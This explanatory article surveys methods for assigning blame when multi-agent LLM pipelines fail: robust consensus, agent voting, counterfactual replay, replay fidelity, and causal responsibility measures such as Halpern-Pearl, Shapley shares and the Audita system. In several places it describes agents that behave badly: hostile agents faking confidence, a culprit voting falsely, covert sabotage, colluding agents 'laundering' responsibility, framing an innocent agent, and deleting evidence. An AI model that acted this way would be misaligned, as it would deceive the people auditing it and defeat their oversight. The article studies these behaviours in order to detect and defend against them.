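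The filter protects the result without identifying who attacked it. In another test, Anand and Pappas had each agent discard the six highest and six lowest proposals when no hostile agents were present. The group agreed in all ten runs, although every discarded proposal came from an honest agent. If three analysts report growth of 15%, 15% and 12%, discarding the highest and lowest leaves 15%. If two of them make the same mistake and report 12%, the filter leaves 12% and discards the correct figure of 15%.

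In the third experiment, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group can tolerate six malicious agents out of seven, or 85.7%. Classical consensus protocols tolerate fewer than a third. The experiment used ten maths questions and ten questions about safe answers, chosen because a strong model got them right and a weak one tended to get them wrong. The "malicious" agents were the weaker model, with ordinary instructions to answer the question. In the most successful version, a small classifier estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity, and agents adopted the answers of more confident neighbours. Only the one strong agent was right at the start, but when every agent could see every other, the whole group ended up with the right answer on all the questions.

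These results are compatible because the tests differed in what the bad agents did and what the honest ones could check. In the number games, the attackers tried to prevent agreement, and the honest agents couldn't tell from a number whether it was a good choice. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the weaker agents gave their best answers, and the group had a signal that pointed to the right one. The classical limit of one third covers the worst possible behaviour by faulty nodes, so a group may well tolerate a larger share of agents that merely make mistakes.

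*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Zheng and colleagues' method in which agents state their own confidence. The test used four strong agents, two weaker ones and one hostile agent that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the share of agents with the right answer fell from 69% to 14% after the agents exchanged answers. Lee and colleagues propose that each agent instead score its neighbours' answers itself and ignore some of the lowest-scoring ones, which kept the share at about 69%. The scores are still a model's opinions, so they may not help against a mistake that most of the agents share.

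Lee and colleagues define an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round, whether it is hostile or follows the protocol and makes a mistake. They treat both cases alike because the other agents cannot tell them apart. This definition suits a system that only has to produce right answers, since a wrong answer does the same damage whatever its cause. But it is a poor basis for assigning responsibility, because it groups an analyst that chose the wrong kind of revenue in good faith with a writer that deliberately altered the figure.

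### Voting on blame

Agents can also vote on which of them caused a failure. Each vote is an opinion, usually about another agent, unlike the signed votes that prove which nodes were at fault in a consensus failure.

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind. A separate model first lists every component that could have caused the failure, including hardware and people. Each agent then reviews its own part of the run and writes a report on its conduct and on any component it suspects. The agents read each other's reports and question one another. Finally, each agent votes in private for one or more components, or for none, and a program adds up the votes.

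They compared this with a single judge that used the same model and read the whole log once. Neither received the correct answer to the task. One set of failures came from Who&When. The other two sets had planted faults, one in a simulated clinic for children learning to walk and the other in a team of twelve trading agents. The table also includes a shorter version of the procedure, in which the agents write their reports and vote without seeing one another's reports.

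| Failures | Model | Single judge | Full procedure | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (121 runs) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 57.9% | 55.4% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| Clinic (150 runs) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 42.0% | 63.3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 18.7% | 30.7% |
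| Trading (102 runs) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 66.7% | 85.3% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 48.0% | 83.3% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The full procedure beat the single judge in eight of the nine settings, and independent voting beat the single judge in all nine. Independent voting also did much better than the full procedure on the clinic and trading runs.

The trading runs show why discussion hurt. Their data feed included financial results from after the simulated date, a harmless oddity that most of the agents mentioned in their reports. When agents voted independently, they usually named the component with the planted fault. After reading the reports, many kept that vote but added the analyst that handled the odd data. That analyst then received at least as many votes as the faulty component. With DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, accuracy fell by 49 percentage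 points when the agents read each other's reports before voting. Having the agents question one another recovered only part of the loss.

Agreement rose at the same time. With DeepSeek, the trading agents were never unanimous when they voted independently, but they were in 55% of runs after reading the reports. Someone who saw only the votes might take this unanimity as strong evidence against the analyst, even though much of it came from the agents copying each other's suspicions.

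Independent voting does not remove errors that agents make because they share a model, and all the agents in each test ran on the same one. In 50 clinic runs, the planted faults included a parent who pressed for too many sessions. Under the full procedure, GPT-OSS 20B agents correctly identified the faulty components in none of these runs, compared with 31 for DeepSeek. Adding more GPT-OSS agents might only have added votes that missed the same faults.

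The comparison also favours voting in two ways. First, the vote-counting program was given the number of faulty components and returned exactly that many, whereas the judge had to decide how many to name. An answer counted only if it matched the true set exactly, so a judge that named the faulty component and one sound one scored zero. Second, the judge ran only once, while independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many tokens on the clinic and trading runs. The experiment does not show how well several independent judges would have done with the same number of tokens.

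### What if the culprit votes?

In this procedure the culprit votes too, if it is an agent. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reasoned that an agent knows its own work best, so they gave the most weight to a vote against oneself. The weight of a vote is

w = 0.25 + ½ × (1 − d/N)

where N is the number of components and d is the number of places in which the vote differs from a simple self-accusation. With the 15 components of the trading system, an agent that accuses only itself has a weight of 0.75. An agent that accuses only one other component differs in two places and has a weight of 0.68. The difference is so small that giving all votes equal weight changed none of the results.

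This weighting favors confessions, but a dishonest culprit would not confess, and its vote against another agent would count almost as much. The main experiments planted faults in the agents' work but did not test a culprit instructed to lie when voting. In one planted fault that came fairly close to sabotage, an agent assigned to argue for an investment pretended to do so while undermining the case. The full procedure identified it in only 3 of 51 runs.

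One false vote matters most in a small group. Of the 121 Who&When runs, 89 had three agents. If the culprit blames an innocent colleague and that colleague correctly blames the culprit, the third agent decides the outcome. In a larger group, one owner may control several votes. Suppose the writer in the revenue-note pipeline changed 15% to 12%, and the company that runs it also runs the checker. If the writer and the checker both blame the analyst, the analyst and the retriever can at best tie the vote by blaming the writer.

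Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's protocol for stalled networks can rely on a majority's testimony because correct nodes never blame each other while the network works. But honest AI agents can blame an innocent agent without meaning to deceive, as the trading agents did with the analyst.

A developer can still use a vote to decide which agent to examine first, especially if the agents run on different models and vote before they see each other's views. The vote should not outweigh direct evidence, such as signed messages showing that the writer changed the analyst's figure.

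## Can rerunning the chain with one step changed reveal the cause?

A vote on blame is a guess about what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. An investigator can test the guess with counterfactual replay, which means restoring the failed run to just before the suspect step, changing that step, and letting the agents continue. The annotators of Who&When only imagined such changes when they labelled its decisive errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of those labels in *DoVer* and considered 14 uncertain, including 7 where they found no clear error at the labelled step.

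### The experiment and its control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, set out the procedure with a control:

1. Choose a step t of the failed run and a replacement action a′.
2. Restore the environment and the conversation to their state just before step t.
3. Carry out a′ instead of the original action a, and let the same agent continue by itself to the end. Do this k times.
4. Restore the same state, repeat the original action a, and again let the agent continue k times.
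5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If Y_j is 1 when the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 when it fails, the effect of the change is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a)

The revenue note shows why the control is needed. Suppose the analyst misread the rise of 12 million as 12%, and the checker recomputes figures only on some runs. If the investigator leaves the 12% in place and reruns the rest, the checker catches the error and the note comes out right 40% of the time. The investigator then corrects the figure to 15%, reruns once and gets a correct note. This proves little, because a change with no effect, such as rewording the analyst's message, would also give a correct note 40% of the time. If the investigator accepts a change when at least one of three reruns gives a correct note, a change with no effect passes with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

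Suppose instead that the note is right in five of five runs with the correction and two of five without it. The estimated effect is 60 percentage points, but this could be luck. If the correction made no difference and seven of the ten runs succeeded, the chance that all five corrected runs would be among the seven is one in twelve. With 20 successes out of 20 against 8 out of 20, that chance falls to less than one in 40,000.

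Canale and Soulis used five continuations for each side of the comparison. They studied 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds and answer customers. They had selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered when restarted, with nothing changed, at its first irreversible action, such as a refund. The average recovery rate there was 3.5%, but when they restarted the same runs at random steps, also with nothing changed, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The control therefore has to start at the same step as the correction.

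In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the required email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen language models each proposed one change. Three of the proposals had very different effects:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
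| Issue a larger refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The larger refund appears to have made matters worse, but without the control it would have looked merely useless. The other two changes helped, although they were nine steps apart.

Across all 62 failures, the changes proposed by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were 5 failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis removed or shortened free text in the replacement actions so that a model could not use it to tell the agent what to do next.

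### What the methods change

Correcting a step requires someone to propose a better action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this by letting the same model choose again at the suspect step and every later one. Shah's software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or swap the model.

A new draw at an early step also brings new draws at all the later ones, so a better result may not be due to the early step. Suppose the analyst gets the growth rate right 40% of the time and the checker never catches a mistake. Restarting at the retriever then gives a correct note 40% of the time, even though the retriever did nothing wrong. Restarting at the analyst also gives a correct note 40% of the time, while restarting at the writer keeps the analyst's wrong figure of 12% and never gives a correct note. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which a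 new draw makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the analyst's.

If the checker recomputes on some runs, however, resampling the checker's step can also lead to a correct note, and the rule then picks the checker. The rule therefore tends to agree more with TraceElephant's definition, the step that made failure unavoidable, than with Who&When's, the earliest step worth correcting.

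In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a model propose three small corrections to each step, and count the step as causal if any of them turns the failure into a success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). They ran the corrected programs against tests on programming tasks, but on two sets of web-search tasks, a language model only predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. A manual check of 30 repairs from each web-search set confirmed about nine in ten.

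The model that wrote the corrections also saw the right answer to the task, but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one set of web-search tasks and 6 on the other. On the first set, the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures, which suggests that most of those repairs depended on knowing the answer. Similarly, replacing the analyst's message with "15%" shows that the correct figure would have made the note correct, but not that the analyst could have found it.

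*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve a diagnosis. It picks a suspect step, tests a repair written for that diagnosis and, if the repair works, uses the result to revise its choice of step. On four sets of failures, it found the error more accurately than other methods that used the same judge model.

Of the five methods, only DoVer was designed for teams of agents. It divides a run into separate attempts at the task, identifies a suspected error in each, and edits the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent. Ma and colleagues reran each edited attempt three times from a saved checkpoint. The reruns succeeded 17.6% to 27.5% of the time on web tasks and 49.0% of the time on maths problems.

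They also checked whether the agents had carried out the edit, because a failed rerun is little evidence about the diagnosis if they had not. One diagnosis was that a browsing agent had failed to open a data file. In the rerun, the agent followed an instruction to open it, but the run still failed because the agent had already opened the file in the original run. Ma and colleagues counted this diagnosis as refuted. In another case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for this, so the result was inconclusive. On the harder web tasks, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive.

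DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of three reruns succeed. In a pipeline that recovers by itself 40% of the time, a useless edit would meet this standard 35% of the time. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that let the agents reconsider after the run, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. But those methods did not restart from the edited step, so the comparison does not show how often the agents would have recovered from there without the edit.

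| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Control | What the test compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | One step, usually by a new draw from the same model | Recorded actions before the step | New draws from the unchanged model | Small synthetic models with known causes |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | One step, by correcting it | Earlier steps | No unchanged rerun from the same step | Actual or predicted success |
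| Lin and colleagues | The conversation, by adding a repair message | Recorded conversation up to that point | Placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step | Labelled error locations |
| Ma and colleagues | The orchestrator's plan or instructions | All steps before the edit | No unchanged rerun from the same step | Actual success over three reruns |
| Canale and Soulis | One action | Environment and conversation before the step | The original action at the same step | Actual success over five reruns |

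### Repair or luck?

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often failed runs recover by chance. They ran three widely used agent frameworks on 200 web tasks each, and 536 of the 600 runs produced failures the study could use. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero.

When the researchers restarted a task, the same failure recurred in 68% of attempts, but only 41% of failures recurred in all three attempts. For a more controlled replay, their software, SymTrace, restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded replies from models and tools until just before the error, then lets them continue live. If an agent makes a request that differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. With SymTrace, the same failure recurred in 81% of attempts, and 52% of failures recurred in all three.

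A replay can end differently even when its beginning is restored perfectly. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. Replay also had little advantage over a full restart in most cases, because the error came after only two or three recorded steps.

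Starting again without guidance repaired 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic repaired 3.7%, so neither kind of feedback did better than starting again without guidance. A targeted method that looked for suspicious behaviour and intervened once with specific advice repaired 20.1%. Intervening at a random step, without that evidence, repaired 3.7%. Chance recovery therefore explains little of the targeted method's success on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of giving good advice.

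Successful runs were also unstable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. One accepted repair was also just a good guess. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, but its output showed that the figure was based on general weather patterns. The rerun still lacked the data whose absence had caused the original failure.

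Some failed runs have no single step that made failure more likely. *Before the Fall* describes a test that compares the failure rate of reruns from a given step with the failure rate of reruns from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely, 5 were already likely to fail at the start, and 7 were too unstable to classify. A run whose analyst misreads every rise as a percentage would belong to the group of 5. Correcting the analyst's figure would still save that run's note, but the developer would need to change the analyst's model or instructions to keep other runs from repeating the mistake.

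### Did the replay restore the original run?

All these comparisons assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a reasonable check can miss a difference. They used a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, and a fixed script in place of a language model. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored five copies, and confirmed that all five had the same hash.

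The five copies then behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshot did not record how far the live run had advanced through the random number generator's sequence, so every copy started the sequence from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, the replay matched the live run in all 24 cases.

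The script retried each failed tool call until it worked, so the final result was the same in every case. Comparing only final results would have hidden the problem. An agent might react differently to a failed call, for example by turning to another source, but the experiment did not test this.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Liu and Lu found that whether a replay succeeds depends on what one compares. They replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, without changing anything or calling a model. The table shows how many replays matched the original.

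| What had to match | With the declared settings | With the random number generator also reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. It shrank from 26 cases to 4 when Liu and Lu ignored the text, and in those 4 cases the databases themselves differed. Ignoring the text is not always safe either, since a live agent might react to a difference in it.

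Even the strictest comparison missed a difference that affected later steps. In one run, both replays matched the original on all three counts. Liu and Lu then added the same short program to each, which logged out of one session and tried to use a login token from earlier in the run. In one replay, the session's token was identical to the earlier one, so logging out cancelled both and the app refused the request. In the other, the tokens differed and the request succeeded. An investigator who changed a step at that point could therefore get opposite results from two replays that had both passed the check. Liu and Lu did not measure how often this would alter a diagnosis.

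### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by rerunning the agent, instead of inferring the cause from the transcript. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with only the suspected part of its history removed, replaced or attributed to a different source. They would accept a judge that only reads transcripts if researchers had validated it on failures tested this way and reported its error rates.

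A model may respond very differently to the same words when they are attributed to a different source. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. An investigator could rerun the writer's step with the 12% figure attributed to another source to test whether the writer accepted it because the analyst had sent it.

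The claim should also come with a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between a restored run and a separately executed reference run, with no edits to either. The investigator sets the required rate in advance. The runs must agree exactly to support a claim about one exact sequence of events, but similar failure rates over repeated runs are enough for a claim about how often the pipeline fails.

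It may be impossible to reproduce replies exactly when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. A model on their own server reproduced all 34 replies.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the methods of Shah, Bonagiri, Lin, Ma and their colleagues comes with such a certificate. Canale and Soulis come closer because, before each change, their software repeats all the recorded actions and confirms that every observation is identical. This is possible because their simulated shop is deterministic.

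The standard leaves the investigator to decide how much to restore. Suppose the analyst also saved its 12% figure in a shared spreadsheet. Correcting only its message would give the writer two conflicting figures, which might never happen in a real run. To learn the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to rerun the chain from before the mistake or correct both the message and the spreadsheet.

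### What replay adds to a signed log

A signed log can prove that the analyst sent 12% and that the writer received it, but not that a different figure would have changed the note. A replay with a proper control provides evidence of that. It cannot show whether the agent broke a rule, as three cases from the revenue-note pipeline illustrate:

| What happened | Did the agent break a stated rule? | Would correcting this step alone have saved the note? |
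|---|---|---|
| The writer changed 15% to 12% despite an instruction to copy figures | Yes | Yes |
| The analyst used revenue from continuing operations when told only to use "revenue" | No | Yes |
| The checker skipped its recomputation, but the filing was the subsidiary's | Yes | No |

A successful correction also doesn't identify where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step would repair the run.

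Replay also depends on the log. If the log omits a document that the analyst read, the investigator restores the wrong state. The agents' owners must still have the same model versions and allow them to run again. The tools need safe substitutes so that a replay doesn't send real emails or move real money. If an owner runs the replay, it could repeat the test and report only the favourable results. The companies would therefore need to agree beforehand on the number of reruns and sign the record of each rerun.

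## How is blame divided when several agents contributed?

A replay that changes one step can reveal a cause only if that step made the difference by itself. Suppose the revenue-note pipeline has two checkers, and either one's approval is enough to publish a note. The writer changes the analyst's 15% to 12%, and both checkers approve the note without recomputing the figure. If an investigator removes either checker's approval and reruns the rest, the note is still published because the other checker approved it. Neither approval made the difference by itself, but the note could not have been published without at least one of them.

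Under Who&When's definition, the decisive error here is the writer's, and neither checker is blamed. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends that definition to failures that no single correction would repair. It chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. The checkers still escape blame, because correcting either one alone changes nothing.

### Causes that a single name cannot capture

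The two approvals are an example of overdetermination, in which either of two acts is enough to cause the outcome. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) warns that a group of agents could arrange this on purpose by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The paper calls this attribution laundering.

One act can also cause an outcome that another act would have caused later. Suppose the first checker's approval publishes the note at once, and the second checker's approval arrives a minute later. The first approval clearly published the note, but without it the second would have done so.

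An agent can contribute to a failure by staying silent. If a pipeline sends notes automatically unless the checker objects within ten minutes, and the checker doesn't respond to a faulty note, the trace contains no step by the checker for a judge to identify.

Several reasonable acts can also add up to a bad result. Suppose growth is 14.45%. The analyst rounds it to 14.5%, and the writer rounds that to 15%, although 14.45% rounds to 14%. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Better record-keeping does not solve it, because there is no decisive step, and they conclude that investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents together. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two agents start from the same version of a program and each make a valid change, and the changes conflict only when they are merged.

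### Testing for a cause

Under the usual legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. This test fails for the two checkers, as it does whenever a backup is available. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible definition in 2001, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

The investigator first describes the situation with variables and equations. Let A and B equal 1 if the first and second checkers approve, and let N equal 1 if the note goes out. If either approval is enough, N = max(A, B). If the note needs both, N = min(A, B). Under the 2015 definition, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

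1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If the note needs both approvals, each approval is a cause. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Both factories are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not polluting.

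If either approval is enough, neither alone is a cause. The two together are a cause, because changing both stops the note, and each approval is "part of a cause" in Halpern's terms. Under the 2001 definition, each approval is a cause by itself, because the investigator may also suppose that the other checker had refused.

Holding variables at their actual values deals with overtaking. In a standard example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's never hits it. If the investigator holds fixed that Billy's rock never hits and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. Similarly, a checker's approval that arrives after publication is not a cause of publication.

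This answer requires a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. If the model includes only who threw, it can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. An investigator who chooses the variables after a failure can therefore influence who counts as a cause. Halpern also says he knows no convincing way to argue that one definition is right, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful.

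### Degrees of responsibility and shares of the harm

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act in question. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

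A Shapley value, which comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on game theory in 1953, divides the harm into shares instead. The investigator imagines removing the agents one after another, in every possible order, and records how much harm each removal prevents. An agent's share is its average over all the orders. Let v(S) be 1 if removing the approvals in S would stop the note, and 0 if it would not. With two checkers, the first checker's share is

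½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

If either approval is enough, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. If the note needs both, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

| | Either approval is enough | The note needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one approval stops the note | No | Yes |
| Each checker's degree of responsibility | ½ | 1 |
| Each checker's Shapley share | ½ | ½ |

Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, which is useful if several owners must split a bill. But the shares are the same whether the checkers were backups for each other or both needed. Degrees of responsibility differ between these two cases, but they add up to 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

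Sardianos and colleagues would report a further number beside the Shapley shares, called the synergy residual. It compares the harm that removing everyone prevents with the total from removing agents one at a time:

[v(everyone) − sum of v(each agent alone)] / v(everyone)

This gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1 when either approval is enough and (1 − 2)/1 = −1 when the note needs both. A value near 1 means no agent was decisive alone, so a group that launders its responsibility raises the number. A known weakness of the measure is that backups engineers add for reliability produce the same pattern as laundering. HANSARD is also still a design that nobody has built.

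None of these numbers reflects what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle is loaded with live bullets and the rest with blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a writer that copies a wrong figure may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but if it had reason to expect only one figure in fifty to be wrong, its degree of blame is 0.02.

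These measures may also differ from what people consider fair. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure consistently matched human participants' judgements.

### From signed messages to a verdict

Audita, the system that Du and Chen propose, combines a signed record like PeerReview's with this kind of causal analysis. Every message has five parts:

m = (a, π, C, φ, σ)

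The author is a and the content is π. C lists the hashes of the earlier messages the author acted on, φ states the message's intended effect, and σ is the author's signature over the other four parts. For example, a checker's approval would cite the draft note in C and state in φ that the approval releases the note. Recipients sign receipts, and at regular intervals a recorder publishes one fingerprint covering all messages from that interval.

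The writer's citation in Audita's record is a signed statement that the writer acted on the analyst's message. An ordinary log would show only that the writer's message came after the analyst's, so readers would have to guess whether one influenced the other.

After a failure, the operator states the bad outcome as a test a program can run, such as "the published growth rate differs from the rate in the filing". Audita collects every verified message that leads to that outcome through a chain of citations. The analysis then has three steps.

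The *production gate* removes any message whose stated effect did not occur or did not contribute to the outcome. For example, it removes an approval that arrived after publication.

*Grading* applies Halpern's 2015 definition to the remaining messages. It also treats a message that a duty required but nobody sent as a possible cause, so a checker that failed to object can receive a grade. If X* is a smallest set of messages that forms a cause, and W* is the set of variables held at their actual values, each member of X* gets the grade

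1/(|X*| + |W*|)

where the bars mean the number of members. An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any of its messages.

Sardianos and colleagues argue that Chockler and Halpern's formula does not work with the 2015 definition, because the formula's k counts variables changed from their actual values and the definition allows no such changes. Du and Chen's formula avoids this problem by counting the members of a joint cause. If either of two approvals would have been enough alone, the two form one joint cause and each gets a grade of ½, as before. The formula also counts variables held fixed, which could halve the grade of an approval that overtook another. The production gate prevents this by removing the overtaken approval first.

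*Replay* then tests each proposed cause by rerunning the episode without it. Audita reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by at least a margin declared in advance. If the models are deterministic, one replay settles this. If they are not, Audita compares n replays with the cause and n without it. To limit the chance of a false report to α, the observed drop must exceed the margin by

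2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

For α = 5%, this threshold is 66 percentage points with 20 replays of each version and 30 points with 100. With only five replays of each, no result could pass it.

The verdict follows the structure of negligence law, covering each agent's duties, whether the agent breached one, whether its conduct was a cause of the outcome, and the resulting harm. Du and Chen call an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and its conduct was a cause.

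In the revenue note example with two checkers, suppose both approvals arrive before the note is published and the publishing program cites both. The table shows the verdict, with Shapley shares for comparison.

| Agent | Conduct | Breached a duty? | Degree of responsibility | Culpable? | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Supplied the right filing | No | 1 | No | 30% |
| Analyst | Calculated 15% | No | 1 | No | 30% |
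| Writer | Changed 15% to 12% | Yes | 1 | Yes | 30% |
| First checker | Approved without recomputing | Yes | ½ | Yes | 5% |
| Second checker | Approved without recomputing | Yes | ½ | Yes | 5% |

The retriever and the analyst did nothing wrong, but they have a degree of 1 because no note would have gone out without their messages. In a simple chain, causal analysis gives nearly every agent the same degree, so we have to distinguish them mainly by their duties. If the second checker had approved only after publication, its degree would fall to 0 and the first checker's would rise to 1. The verdict would still record the second checker's breach, but not as a cause of the outcome.

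Du and Chen stress that their degrees are not shares of a loss and that a verdict is not a ruling on liability. The owners could still agree to divide a loss by Shapley shares, calculated among the culpable agents alone. Removing the writer's message is decisive in four of the six possible orders of removal, and removing each checker's approval is decisive in one. On a loss of $60,000, the writer's owner would pay $40,000 and each checker's owner $10,000.

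Du and Chen's formal definition does not require the breach to have affected the outcome. If a writer copied an incorrect growth rate of 12% and broke a rule only by misspelling the company's name, it would still count as culpable for the growth rate. An investigator can detect such a case by rerunning the episode with only the spelling corrected and checking whether the growth rate is still wrong.

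### What an insider can and cannot do

Du and Chen prove several guarantees, which rest on three assumptions:

- **Replay.** The auditor can rerun every component exactly. Even with software designed to give the same output in any batch, Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. With models that an auditor cannot rerun exactly, the evidence becomes statistical.
- **Recorded channel.** Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
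- **Keys.** Nobody steals a signing key. The owner of a key may be as dishonest as it likes.

The third assumption still allows an attack. Suppose a news agent sends the writer a daily market summary, which has no bearing on the growth rate. A malicious writer changes 15% to 12% only on days when the summary arrives, and cites the summary. Without the summary, the note would have been right. The news agent is therefore a cause of the error, with a degree of responsibility of 1, although it did what it should. All the signatures are valid, and an honest replay confirms the result.

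Under Theorem 1, such an attack can never make an agent culpable if that agent followed its duties, because an auditor checks duties only against the agent's own record and does not count another agent's accusation as evidence of a breach. PeerReview similarly guarantees that no correct node is ever exposed. Du and Chen acknowledge that the theorem holds because they built the verdict to satisfy it. The theorem does not protect an agent that broke a minor rule, since a malicious writer could make that agent a cause as well.

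Theorem 2 deals with the attacker. It requires each agent to have a registered reference policy, which describes how the agent would normally behave. If other agents' departures from their policies made an innocent agent more responsible, an auditor can always find a smallest set of departures whose reversal, perhaps with other departures left in place, undoes the increase. The innocent agent is pivotal when every departure is in place and not pivotal when none is, so some set of departures must have caused the change. In the example, the auditor replaces the writer's conduct with its registered policy, and the market summary no longer matters. This gives the auditor a certificate against the writer that others can check by replay.

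The attacker need not have caused the harm. In a simulated factory, one agent properly sends a vehicle down a corridor, where it hits a person because another agent has set an unsafe speed. The attacker's registered policy would have sent a second vehicle down the same corridor, making a collision inevitable. By holding that vehicle back, the attacker makes the first vehicle's route decisive without contributing to the collision. A certificate can still name the attacker, because it explains why the innocent agent became decisive, not why the collision happened.

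**Theorem 3** concerns destroyed evidence. Audita reports each agent's responsibility as a range covering every way of filling the gaps in the record. Suppose someone deletes the second checker's approval after the recorder has published its fingerprint. Because the approval may or may not have existed, the second checker's range becomes 0 to ½ and the first checker's becomes ½ to 1. Under the theorem, deleting evidence can lower the bottom of a culprit's range but never the top, and Audita will list the missing messages with their authors. An agent can therefore create doubt by destroying evidence, but it cannot clear itself. The guarantee does not cover messages that disappear before the recorder publishes the fingerprint.

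### Tests on maths problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of agents solving school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers working in parallel, an aggregator that had to combine their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier. They used three sets of 480 cases, with planted faults designed to resemble those in real systems. The main tests used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, for both the agents and the competing judge.

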